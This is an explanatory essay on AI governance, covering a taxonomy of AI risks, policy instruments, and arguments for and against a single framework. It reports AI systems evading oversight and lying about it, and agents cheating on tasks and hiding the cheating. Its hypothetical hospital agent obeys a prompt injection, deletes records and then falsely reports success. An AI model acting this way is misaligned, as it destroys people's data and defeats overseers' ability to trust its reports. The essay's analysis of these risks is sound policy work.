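# Why one comprehensive governance framework for AI is hard to build

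## Four kinds of AI risk and the tools for governing them

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance consists of the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that limit the harm AI systems do. Much of the debate concerns scope. Some writers want one comprehensive regime for all the main risks. Others prefer a separate tool for each risk, institutions with overlapping responsibilities, or a layered or modular design that legislators can change one part at a time. The choice depends a good deal on how much the risks differ and what each policy tool can cover.

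### The four risks

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways it can arise. Developers may set a goal that is a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making them more accurate. A model may also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place in a game, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. More seriously, in laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done.

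Adversarial abuse, or misuse, is the deliberate use or manipulation of an AI system to cause harm. For example, a fraudster might clone an executive's voice to persuade an employee to transfer money. Attackers can also target AI systems themselves, such as agents, which carry out tasks using software tools with little human oversight. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or database that an agent will read, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes.

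An accident is unintended harm caused by error, unreliability or careless deployment, when no attacker is involved and the system does not have a wrong aim. For example, one AI system cited a nonexistent reduced fare for bereaved passengers.

Labour effects are changes in jobs, wages and bargaining power caused by the use of AI. According to one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, writing jobs on an online labour platform had fallen by 2% four months after the release of ChatGPT, and writers' monthly earnings had fallen by 5.2%. These losses did not involve any malfunction or misuse of AI. But another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%.

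### Accidents, misuse and structure

Analysts used to sort AI risks into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) added a third category, structure. They argued that the first two cover only the last step before a harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved, although the causes often go back much further.

The three categories differ in whose behaviour would have had to change to prevent the harm. For misuse, it is a malicious person's, and policy can target that person's motives, incentives or access to the technology. For an accident, it is that of an engineer who could have been more patient, competent or cautious. For a structural risk, changing any one person's behaviour does little to reduce the danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became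 so steep than what set the snow moving. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one much-debated reading, its interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, even though the trains ran as their builders intended.

One of their structural examples is labour displacement, because AI may make it more attractive for firms to replace workers with capital. The 2019 scheme has no separate category for misalignment, so it has to go under accidents, which the two authors define as harm from systems that behave in unintended ways.

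They also point out that what looks like a plain accident can have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

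Six years later, Dafoe co-authored *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that split the accident class in two. Misalignment is when the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and a mistake is when it causes harm without knowing. ("Knowing" is very broad here and includes a bias the model has learned as a kind of instinct.) Shah and colleagues made the split because the remedies differ. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and releasing a product in stages, helps a lot against mistakes. For misalignment, they borrow from computer security and treat the AI system as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and limiting its access. Structural risks often each need their own approach, and may require new norms or institutions that no single developer can supply.

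Sorting AI risks by remedy is more useful for governance, even though an outsider will find it hard to establish what a system "knew".

### The headings of the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest thing to an official overview of AI risks. More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, contributed to the February 2026 edition under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It groups risks under three headings: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which come from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy. The table shows where the four kinds of risk fall in each scheme. Two entries in the table, misalignment in the 2019 column and labour effects in the 2025 one, are based on the general definitions in those schemes.

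| Risk | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Accident | Misalignment | Malfunction, under "loss of control" |
| Adversarial abuse | Misuse | Misuse | Malicious use |
| Accident | Accident | Mistake | Malfunction, under "reliability challenges" |
| Labour effects | Structure | Structural risk | Systemic risk, under "labour market impacts" |

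Labour effects are separate from the other three risks in every column, but the placement of misalignment varies. Bengio and colleagues group it with ordinary unreliability because they define a malfunction as any failure to operate as the developer or user intended. They note that their categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive", and they discuss prompt injection, for example, in both the chapter on cyberattacks and the one on reliability. They also use "systemic risk" differently from the European Union's AI Act, where it refers to risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.

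Other schemes divide AI risks differently. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) groups them into five areas, more by type of impact than by cause. Employment falls under "Social Cognition and Structural Risks". Loss of control and the spread of dangerous capabilities both fall under catastrophic and existential risks, so misalignment and abuse partly merge. A taxonomy of catastrophic risks in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) covers malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AI, but has no heading for jobs.

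*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) says that "a differentiated risk typology implies differentiated governance". It seems right that different kinds of risk need different tools. That does not settle whether they need separate frameworks, because a single law can contain many different tools.

### The instruments

*Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), sorts instruments, or individual policy tools, partly by whether they prevent harm or respond to it and partly by the actor they target. Possible targets include chip makers, cloud companies, data suppliers, model developers, businesses that deploy AI, online platforms and end users. Most rows below draw on that primer. The row on permissions reflects a point in Bengio and colleagues, and the last two rows add standard tools of labour and tax policy.

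| Instrument | What it acts on | When it acts | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Foreign buyers' access to advanced chips | Before harm | National governments |
| Customer checks | Who rents large amounts of computing power | Before harm | Cloud companies, which report to government |
| Licences (proposed) | Training runs above a set size | Before harm | Government, with cloud companies as gatekeepers |
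| Disclosure duties | What developers publish about their models and safety plans | Mostly before harm | Developers, under a regulator or attorney general |
| Testing and audits | A model's capabilities and weaknesses | Mostly before release | Developers, outside evaluators, government institutes |
| Technical standards | Methods of design and testing | Before harm | Industry or government bodies |
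| Procurement rules | The products that public agencies buy | Before harm | Government buyers |
| Bans | Particular uses, such as AI therapy chatbots in Illinois | Before harm | Legislatures, city councils and enforcement agencies |
| Limits on permissions | What an AI agent may read, change or delete | Before harm | The organisation that deploys the agent |
| Incident reporting | Failures and near misses in use | After harm, or after a near miss | Developers and deployers, who notify an agency |
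| Liability | Those legally responsible for a harm | After harm, though the threat deters beforehand | Courts |
| Compulsory insurance | The money to pay for harm | Premiums before, compensation after | Insurers, under a legal mandate |
| Taxes on automation | The relative cost of workers and machines | Before job loss | Tax authorities |
| Retraining and wage insurance | Displaced workers' skills and incomes | Usually after job loss | Labour ministries and employment services |

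Wage insurance pays a displaced worker part of the gap between the old wage and a lower new one.

Companies also govern themselves, sometimes because a law requires it. The 23 subcategories of *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) include board oversight, protections against conflicts of interest, and channels for whistleblowers. Because these measures act inside the firm, they may change what a developer releases, but they do little for a worker whose employer has bought the product.

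Most of the tools in the table act on a machine, its makers or its users, while the labour tools act mainly on workers' incomes and employers' costs. That difference will matter for anyone who wants to combine all of these tools in one framework.

### Three meanings of "single framework"

People who call for a single framework do not always want the same thing. They may mean one statute that covers all the main risks of AI. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known attempt at such a law. The label "AI law" can hide how much such a statute would have to cover. LawAI compares Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which targets bias in automated decisions, with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which addresses catastrophic risks from the most capable models. The press has described both as landmark AI legislation, though their aims are completely different.

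They may instead mean a single agency with the staff and powers to oversee AI wherever it is used. In the United States, specialised regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration for medical devices and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration for cars already police safety and integrity in their own fields. A single AI agency would have to take over some of that work or coordinate it.

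Or they may mean one international body. The United Nations has one of a sort, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which the General Assembly established in 2025 with 40 expert members. UNRIC's *AI explained*, a briefing from a UN information centre, describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". The panel produces reports that governments can use, and its work feeds into a Global Dialogue on AI Governance among member states. A body with power to bind states would be a much bigger step. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted in 2019 that countries have no overarching legitimate authority to put an ideal scheme of regulation into effect.

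Any of these three can exist without the others, so an argument for one is not necessarily an argument for the other two. A country can pass a single statute and leave enforcement to ten agencies, or it can have one agency enforce ten statutes. An international body might set rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, but have no authority over how a hospital uses those models.

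### A hypothetical hospital

In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys an AI agent to manage its patient records. A software company built the agent on a frontier developer's model. The hospital lets the agent read every incoming document and change or delete any file, and it dismisses the clerks who used to check this work. An attacker then sends in a referral letter with hidden instructions to delete records, and the agent deletes several thousand. That evening it reports to the managers that all is well, which the hidden instructions did not tell it to do.

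The dismissals are a labour effect. The clerks lose their wages whether or not anything goes wrong later.

Granting the agent wide permissions is careless deployment, which falls under accident risk. Bengio and colleagues name three features of a deployment that affect how much damage an AI system could do if it escaped human control: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it is permitted to do. These features apply equally to this smaller case, and the hospital's deployment rates high on all three. Even without an attacker, an agent that may delete any file could one day delete the wrong ones.

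The planted letter and the deletion it called for are both adversarial abuse, although the permissions determined how much could be deleted. Such attacks are particularly hard to defend against because they arrive in material that neither the user nor the developer controls.

The false report counts as misalignment if the agent was aiming for a report that looked good rather than one that was true, and as an accident if the agent had simply lost track of what it had done. The agent's logs might not be enough to tell which it was.

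The dismissals also remove the clerks, who were the people most likely to compare the report with the files. A manager could still do it, but checking takes effort. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, which Bengio and colleagues cite, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work.

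## The case for one comprehensive regime

By late 2026, all three kinds of single framework had prominent advocates. The case for a single agency begins with the argument in Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) that the United States keeps governing new technology with laws meant for something else. Asad Ramzanali advised members of Congress and then served as a deputy director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *The Race to Regulate New Tech* (2026).

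### Regulatory debt and a single agency

The term "regulatory debt" is adapted from "technical debt", the programmer Ward Cunningham's 1992 name for a problem in software. Programmers working to a deadline take shortcuts that get the product out but make the code harder to build on. Each new feature takes more work to add than the last, until the team has to stop and rewrite the underlying code.

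Regulatory debt builds up similarly when a government makes do with laws from "a different political economy" that legislators wrote for other industries and aims. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed its competitor OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule.

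The debt also includes markets that Congress has never regulated. Developers train models on cloud infrastructure they rent or own, using data from the web, social media and data brokers. People reach the models through search engines, browsers, app stores and voice assistants. Ramzanali and Lenhart blame the lack of rules in these markets for concentrated ownership, business secrecy and widespread corporate surveillance. They accept that laws for a few frontier developers "may be necessary today" but call such laws "wholly incomplete". A duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities, for instance, would not restrict the brokers who sold the personal records used to train it.

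They therefore want Congress to create one expert agency, which would enforce rules with four purposes:

- requiring safety testing and transparency
- encouraging competition
- protecting data from surveillance and theft
- preparing for whatever technology comes next

They would not accept an industry self-regulator without a government agency overseeing it. Safety testing could help against misalignment, abuse and accidents, and data protection could help against some kinds of abuse. None of the four duties is directly about jobs, so even this broad agency would leave most labour effects to other bodies.

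Other proposals for an agency vary widely in scope. Marwick (2026), in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*, notes that Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November 2026, had called for a federal agency to regulate frontier models. *A Federal AI Authority*, a campaign page by Poulos, a congressional candidate in Massachusetts, goes much further. It proposes a body that could write rules, audit companies, fine them and block or withdraw any deployment. Developers of the largest models, and of high-risk systems in regulated fields, would have to show that their products were safe before releasing them. Poulos mentions employment, but is concerned there with AI systems that make decisions about people, not with AI replacing them.

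Any such agency would still face some coordination problems, because its work would overlap with that of existing regulators. The Federal Trade Commission has already explained how its powers over unfair and deceptive practices apply to AI, and the Food and Drug Administration has issued guidance on AI in medical devices. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, points out that Congress would have to define where a new agency's authority ended.

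Oversight is another difficulty. Governing complex technology takes expert agencies, but Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that their expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, Congress and the public to follow. American law has responded by requiring agencies to keep records and give reasons. In Caputo's view, those requirements have accumulated to the point that they make government both harder to understand and less effective. A single AI agency would concentrate this problem and could accumulate burdensome requirements of its own.

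### One rule for the whole country

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also wants Congress to act, but for nearly opposite reasons. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an October commentary on Senator Maria Cantwell's frontier AI framework, Londono (2026) says a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but it would have to be a "unifying, preemptive statute", meaning one that overrides state laws on the same subject. Londono's reason is that a patchwork of rules for other digital technologies proved costly, confusing and self-defeating.

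The cost comes mostly from duplication. A company that sells one product across the country has to work out which states' laws apply, and may then have to give each state a different safety plan, audit or report. The extra paperwork does not necessarily make the product safer. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that administrative costs multiply under such laws and that firms shift their attention from innovation to compliance. It also worries that a shortage of qualified auditors could delay even large developers. Some state officials share the concern. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* cites Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, who asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, including his own state's.

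The White House took the same position in March 2026, when it asked Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard" and "not fifty discordant ones", as quoted in Just Security's critical commentary *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*.

Cato's version of the one rule would contain little. In *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, Huddleston (2026) would first ask whether existing regulations already cover a concern, and would add rules only for specific harms from specific uses. Huddleston argues that nobody in 2026 can foresee where AI is going, any more than people in 1996 could foresee the internet, and that a detailed law might block something better. Huddleston cites AI products whose launch in Europe was delayed by concerns about the EU's data protection law. For worries about jobs, Huddleston recommends AI literacy and education.

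Huddleston disagrees with Ramzanali and Lenhart about more than preemption. Huddleston sees older laws as the natural place to start, while they see reliance on those laws as the problem. They want a single authority to handle many connected problems, whereas Huddleston wants one rule, preferably short, that applies to the whole country.

Congress could also create a federal framework without preempting state laws, or preempt them without creating one. Poulos's proposal, for instance, would add a parallel tier of state regulators if the courts did not let Congress shield the federal agency from the president. *Congress Should Do Something*, a LawAI commentary (Bullock, 2026), calls the proposed Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but Bullock thinks its sweeping preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good as written.

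### An agency on the nuclear model

The usual model for an international regime is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities and can report violations to the United Nations. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) lists the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, among those who have called for a similar body for AI. Kerry and colleagues prefer a network of institutions. In September 2026, a candidate to succeed Guterres also called for AI regulation akin to that of nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026).

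A week later the heads of the leading AI companies addressed the UN Security Council. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both asked for safeguards. Amodei wanted common standards for testing and dealing with misuse and loss of control. The British foreign secretary wanted "a single set of global standards". Yoshua Bengio called for licences for frontier AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Standards and licences do not necessarily require a new agency, since national governments could apply both. The United States rejected any "new global governance structure" at the same meeting. In November Guterres nonetheless asked states to establish a multilateral framework with independent oversight within the next year, according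 to *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

Few of these appeals explain how an international body would work. Judit Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* does, and it compares the IAEA with the World Trade Organisation, the IEEE (an engineers' association that sets technical standards) and ICANN (which manages internet domain names). The fast and adaptable institutions tend to lack enforcement powers, while those that have them are often slow and politicised.

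Bayer's organisation would try to combine the strengths of both. States, companies, researchers and civil society would all be members, under a short charter on transparency, non-malicious use and minimum safety standards. Regions such as the European Union could agree on stricter rules among themselves. A rapid-response unit and a scientific crisis board could meet within hours of a warning.

The organisation would enforce its rules through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let customers' software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. It would license the APIs that give access to high-risk models and keep a register of them, perhaps under a new internet domain, ".aiapi". An operator that broke the rules could lose its place on the register, its access keys or both. States could veto basic standards but could not interfere with technical enforcement. Bayer hopes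 this would avoid the need for treaty ratification or state coercion.

That seems optimistic. The scheme depends on the cooperation of the companies that issue the access keys, or on a government that can compel it. Bayer acknowledges that users could get round the register with unlicensed or cloned APIs, and that private systems might never appear on it. Later events have made this last gap look serious. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, describe experiments that led to cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The developers had not yet released the models involved, so a licence for customer access would not have stopped the attacks.

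Bayer's plan is also much narrower than the phrase "international AI agency" suggests. It would apply worldwide but cover only catastrophic risks, whether from autonomous AI or from people who abuse it. It leaves out privacy, bias and market regulation because countries are unlikely to agree on them, and Bayer says explicitly that it is not a single global regulator.

### The premises behind the proposals

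Four premises recur in these arguments, though no advocate relies equally on all of them.

**The risks have common sources.** *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* describes AI agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. Bengio said the companies responsible admit that their products pose catastrophic risks but say they are caught in a race. If competition makes developers careless about several dangers at once, it makes sense to regulate the developers rather than each danger. But that supports a common rule for frontier developers more than a regulator for all of AI. National regulators could apply such a rule if they all held to it, which would be hard to achieve. Careless development also explains labour effects less well, because an employer can replace staff with a product that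 its developer built and tested with great care.

**Expertise is scarce.** Lenhart (2026), in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, reports that congressional committees have just over half the staff they had at their peak in the early 1990s. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* points out that many of the people who understand AI best already work for the companies that Congress might regulate. Both pieces are about Congress, but regulators have to recruit from the same pool, and building good teams at ten agencies would be harder than building one at a single agency.

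Even so, agencies can share experts without merging. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* reports Cantwell's view that the national laboratories and government specialists in cybersecurity, biodefence and nuclear security should lead the testing of frontier models. A new agency would have to borrow these specialists or hire them away from their current employers. A shared testing centre would meet most of the need for shared expertise.

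**Gaps between regulators are dangerous**, and this is probably the best argument for a single body. Agencies can share information and refer cases to one another, but they cannot use a power that none of them has. If a new kind of harm falls outside every agency's remit, they may coordinate only to find that none of them is responsible. But a single agency can also have gaps. MacCarthy and Beier's cases happened during development and testing, and an agency with power only over released models would have missed them. Congress would have to create the missing power, and could give it to an existing agency.

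**Duplicated compliance is costly.** One rule, or several regulators who accept the same audit and incident report, would remove much of the duplication without a new body. The cost may also be smaller than Cato suggests where state laws have similar requirements. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that California and New York both require the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents. Much of the same work could therefore satisfy both states, though conflicting rules would be harder to satisfy. A federal agency without preemption could make duplication worse by adding another set of forms to those the states require.

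In the hospital case, separate American agencies might each do their own job well. The Food and Drug Administration could examine the records agent if it counted as a medical device, the Federal Trade Commission could investigate any deceptive claims by the software company, and the police could pursue whoever sent the letter. None would have much reason to connect the agent's false report with the dismissal of the clerks who might have caught it. A single agency could investigate the permissions, the attack, the report and the missing human check together. It could also find out whether agents built on the same model were giving false reports in banks or schools, and raise this with the frontier developer. But it would discover the role of the dismissals only if its investigators asked about staffing, and none of the four duties that Ramzanali and Lenhart propose would clearly require them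 to.

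## The case for separate instruments

In *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025), Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, and Colton Crum, a doctoral candidate in computer science at the University of Notre Dame, conclude that no single law or regulator will be sufficient for AI and that governments will need several kinds of tool. They stress how much AI systems differ, whereas advocates of a single regime focus on what the harms of AI have in common.

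### Variety in design, use and problems

AI systems vary in design. Engineers can connect the parts of a neural network in many ways, and an arrangement they invented for language also works for images and for predicting how proteins fold. Training adds more variety, because small changes in the data can alter how a model behaves, and the tuning can become so complex that nobody can make exactly the same model twice.

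Uses vary even more. Many AI products do one job, such as classifying tumours, and there are many such jobs. Foundation models add to the range because their broad training lets one model do many kinds of work, including work its developers never had in mind. Coglianese and Crum, who compare these models to Swiss army knives, cite one study that found at least a hundred categories of use for large language models and another that counted over 1,300 non-military uses of AI in the US federal government as of 2023.

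Different uses of AI cause different problems. A tool that misreads cancer scans and a tool that brakes a car too late can both kill people, but finding the faults would take different experts. The same language model can invent court cases for a lawyer and, in a social media product, contribute to a teenager's self-harm. The risk also depends on the user, since an experienced lawyer should notice an invented case but a prisoner without a lawyer probably will not.

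Governments already deal with this kind of variety in knives through separate rules, none of which could replace another. Airports keep knives out of aircraft cabins, licensing boards decide who may use them in surgery, hospitals count them after an operation, and criminal law covers stabbings.

The comparison with knives is limited because a frontier developer, unlike a knife maker, can change the behaviour of thousands of products already in use by updating one model. The variety of AI uses is therefore a stronger argument against a single set of rules for everyone who deploys AI than against a single set for the few companies that train the largest models.

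### What each tool can do

Coglianese and Crum think prescriptive rules, which tell a company exactly how to build or use a product, will be infeasible for foundation models. The public has found uses for these models that surprised their developers, so a regulator could hardly list every use in advance, let alone attach the right precaution to each. The models also change after release, so a rule about one design could soon be out of date.

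A performance standard specifies a result and leaves the method to the company. This can work for a narrow job with a measurable outcome, even if the product runs on a general-purpose model. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a restaurant that uses a model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen. If the restaurant then lets the same model answer questions about allergies, a mistake could kill a customer, and a standard for accurate orders would not cover that mistake. Regulators also need a way to check compliance. In many cases, perhaps most, Coglianese and Crum expect performance standards to be no more feasible than prescriptive rules.

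A disclosure rule may require a company to tell people that they are dealing with AI, or to publish its system's results on certain tests. People who know they are dealing with AI can be on their guard and report errors. Published results could let buyers compare products, much as nutrition labels do. But the regulator has to pick tests that capture the real problems, and companies can learn to score well without making their systems much safer. Ordinary buyers also struggle to understand the technical documents that developers publish now.

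Liability has the advantage that nobody needs to predict the harm. Coglianese and Crum think AI governance has to include it, but it applies only after someone has been harmed. A claimant may not know whether to blame the developer, the supplier of the training data, the firm that adapted the model or the person who used it badly. Legal tests based on what a reasonable person could have foreseen are also awkward to apply to AI, because models often solve tasks in unintuitive ways. Very strict liability could discourage useful products along with dangerous ones.

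### Management-based regulation

All four tools run into trouble because they require a regulator, a buyer or a court to know a lot about the product. Management-based regulation shifts much of the work of understanding the product to the company. The law requires the company to write a plan for finding and monitoring its product's risks, set up protective procedures, and record what it changes as it learns more. For an AI developer, the procedures might include audits and red teaming, in which experts try to make the system fail. The developer would tell its users about known problems and give them a way to report new ones. Regulators or outside auditors check the plan and whether the company follows it, and they can order an emergency audit if they hear of a dangerous defect.

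Coglianese and Crum call this approach "arguably the only regulatory strategy" that can handle the variety of foundation models. Regulators in other fields already use it where hazards differ from firm to firm.

Requiring companies to plan for harms looks rather like a single framework. Congress could pass one statute telling every developer and every large user of AI to plan for all foreseeable harms, and have one agency audit the plans. The statute could be short, because the details that vary between companies would go in their own plans. The safety frameworks that California and New York already require are similar.

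The resemblance is only partial, because an auditor has to judge whether a plan is good, and judging a hospital's plan takes different knowledge from judging a bank's. Specialised regulators would still be necessary. Coglianese and Crum also expect regulators to combine the plans with other tools. A legislature could reasonably impose the same duty in every sector while keeping the expertise spread across specialised regulators.

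A plan also covers only what a company can recognise as a problem with its product, which leaves out jobs lost to a product that works as advertised. Even for safety, the approach depends on the company's motives. Firms know their own tools better than a regulator does, but Coglianese and Crum add that firms must also have the right incentives. A firm without those incentives could write a long plan for the auditors and carry on as before. Coglianese and Crum also warn that managers may relax their efforts when regulators stop paying attention.

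### Defences where the harm occurs

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the main protection against misuse has to be "downstream" of the model, at the places attackers target. They would put many of these defences outside the AI industry.

Phishing is hard to prevent by changing the model. An attacker searches social media for employees of a large company, picks a target, writes a persuasive personal email, and uses the stolen password to get into an account. The model receives only the request for a persuasive email. The information that would distinguish fraud from marketing is in the attacker's own software. If the developer trains the model to refuse such requests, it will also refuse honest marketers. The developer could give the model far more information about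 each user, but that would create another store of personal data that could be stolen. Email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training work better, and they also protect against phishing by people. The equivalent for biological weapons is screening orders for dangerous materials.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that training models to behave well reduces harmful and biased outputs and slows down casual attackers, but they don't expect it to stop a determined attacker.

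For accidents, they favour rules for each sector and cite self-driving cars as a success. Waymo, which reportedly has a cautious safety culture, became the market leader, while Cruise, which was more aggressive, lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Federal, state and local regulators shared the oversight, with fairly light rules and the threat of revoking a licence. Regulation worked less well for social media, where harms were hard to trace to a particular product and regulators were slow to act. Sector rules thus seem to work best where a failure is as visible as a car crash, but the harms from some uses of AI will be harder to trace, like those of social media.

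Narayanan and Kapoor extend the downstream approach to misalignment, although they regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They reason that a company will give an AI system important work only after the system has done well at less important work, so one that badly misreads its instructions would fail early. The attacks by unreleased models that MacCarthy and Beier describe do not fit this reasoning well. Better security at Hugging Face might have stopped the attack there, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Tighter control of the experiment might also have stopped it, but that is the responsibility of the developer and whoever regulates it.

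They also want several regulators, perhaps even competing ones, rather than a single one, because they worry about single points of failure. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in one dominant AI model could likewise affect everything built on it. But they admit that dividing authority could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one were built. Their case against a single regulator is therefore weaker for readers who consider superintelligent AI a serious possibility.

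Downstream defence is also hard to organise. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 reply to the writer Derek Thompson, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), acknowledges that it needs action from many more people than a restriction on AI companies does. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and someone has to warn schools and power companies about new threats. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is not known for its competence at this. They still prefer downstream defence to restrictions on access, which they think would gain a few months at most before open models caught up.

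*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) charts how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation and organisational habit. Many AI executives score high on the first and low on the second, and defenders of existing institutions do the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both seriously. In medicine, for instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Others might end the discussion there, but Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make the trials faster.

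They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to measure how close AI is to automating AI research, but their preferred defences have hardly changed since 2025. They want a broad portfolio of defences in which alignment is one part, and call resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected part.

The hospital case shows both the appeal and the limits of separate tools. Kapoor and Narayanan name hospitals among the institutions with weak defences against AI-enabled attacks. A scanner for incoming documents might have caught the planted letter, a limit on permissions would have stopped the agent from deleting thousands of records, and a backup would have restored them. These measures would help even if the letter had come from an ordinary hacker or the agent had deleted the files by mistake. A management duty would have required the hospital to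 write down what could go wrong before it switched the agent on, and the software company could have been liable for some of the damage. The false report is harder to deal with downstream once the clerks have gone. Replacing the clerks' wages would take another tool, something like wage insurance. If a different organisation were responsible for each tool, the problem of connecting the dismissals with the false report would remain.

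### How many instruments a government needs

Economists have a rule that a government generally needs n independent instruments to reach n independent targets. Jan Tinbergen, the first director of the Dutch Central Planning Bureau, worked it out in 1952 for governments trying to steer several parts of an economy at once. Tinbergen (1959) later described policy design as a problem in which the aims are given and the means are unknown, so he could compare the number of equations with the number of unknowns.

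A stylised example with invented numbers shows how this works for AI. A government wants to reduce misuse by an amount y₁ and accidents by an amount y₂. It can restrict access to powerful models (x₁), and it can make developers open their models to outside testers (x₂). Their effects are:

y₁ = x₁ − 2x₂

y₂ = x₁ + x₂

Restricting access reduces both problems. Outside testers find faults, which reduces accidents, but letting more people examine a model also gives them more chances to steal or abuse it. That is why x₂ has a minus sign in the first equation.

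Suppose the targets are y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 4. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 3x₂ = 3, so x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 3. With two instruments, the government can hit both targets exactly.

With access restriction alone, x₂ is zero and both outcomes equal x₁, which cannot be both 1 and 4. The government could set x₁ at 4, which would meet its accident target and reduce misuse by more than it planned. If the targets were minimums, this one instrument would be enough. But Tinbergen's rule is about exact targets, which make sense here if restriction also does harm, for example because doctors and researchers lose access to useful models.

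The instruments also have to be independent. If outside testing had the same effect as access restriction on both problems, the government would in practice have only one instrument.

Tinbergen's rule concerns the number of instruments, not the number of institutions. One agency that controlled both access and testing could solve the two equations and set both instruments at once. The rule therefore counts against using a single tool for every risk, such as a licence with no other rules behind it. Most advocates of a comprehensive regime have in mind a single statute or agency with many tools, which is compatible with the rule.

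### Which agency should hold which instrument

If two agencies hold the instruments, it matters which agency holds which. In 1962, the economist Robert Mundell considered this problem for countries where one authority set interest rates and another set the budget. He argued that each authority should aim at the target on which its own instrument has the greater relative influence. With the wrong pairing, each authority's corrections push the other further from its target.

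In the same example, suppose a misuse agency and an accident agency take turns, each setting its own instrument to hit its own target exactly, given what the other has just done. The obvious arrangement gives access restriction (x₁) to the misuse agency and outside testing (x₂) to the accident agency. With outside testing at zero, the misuse agency sets x₁ to 1. The accident agency then needs x₂ = 3 to reach its target of 4. That much outside testing increases misuse, so the misuse agency raises x₁ to 7. Accidents then fall by more than planned, so the accident agency cuts x₂ to −3, and so on. The table compares this with the opposite arrangement, in which the misuse agency controls outside testing and the accident agency controls access. The solution is again x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1.

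| Round | x₁, obvious pairing | x₂, obvious pairing | x₁, swapped pairing | x₂, swapped pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
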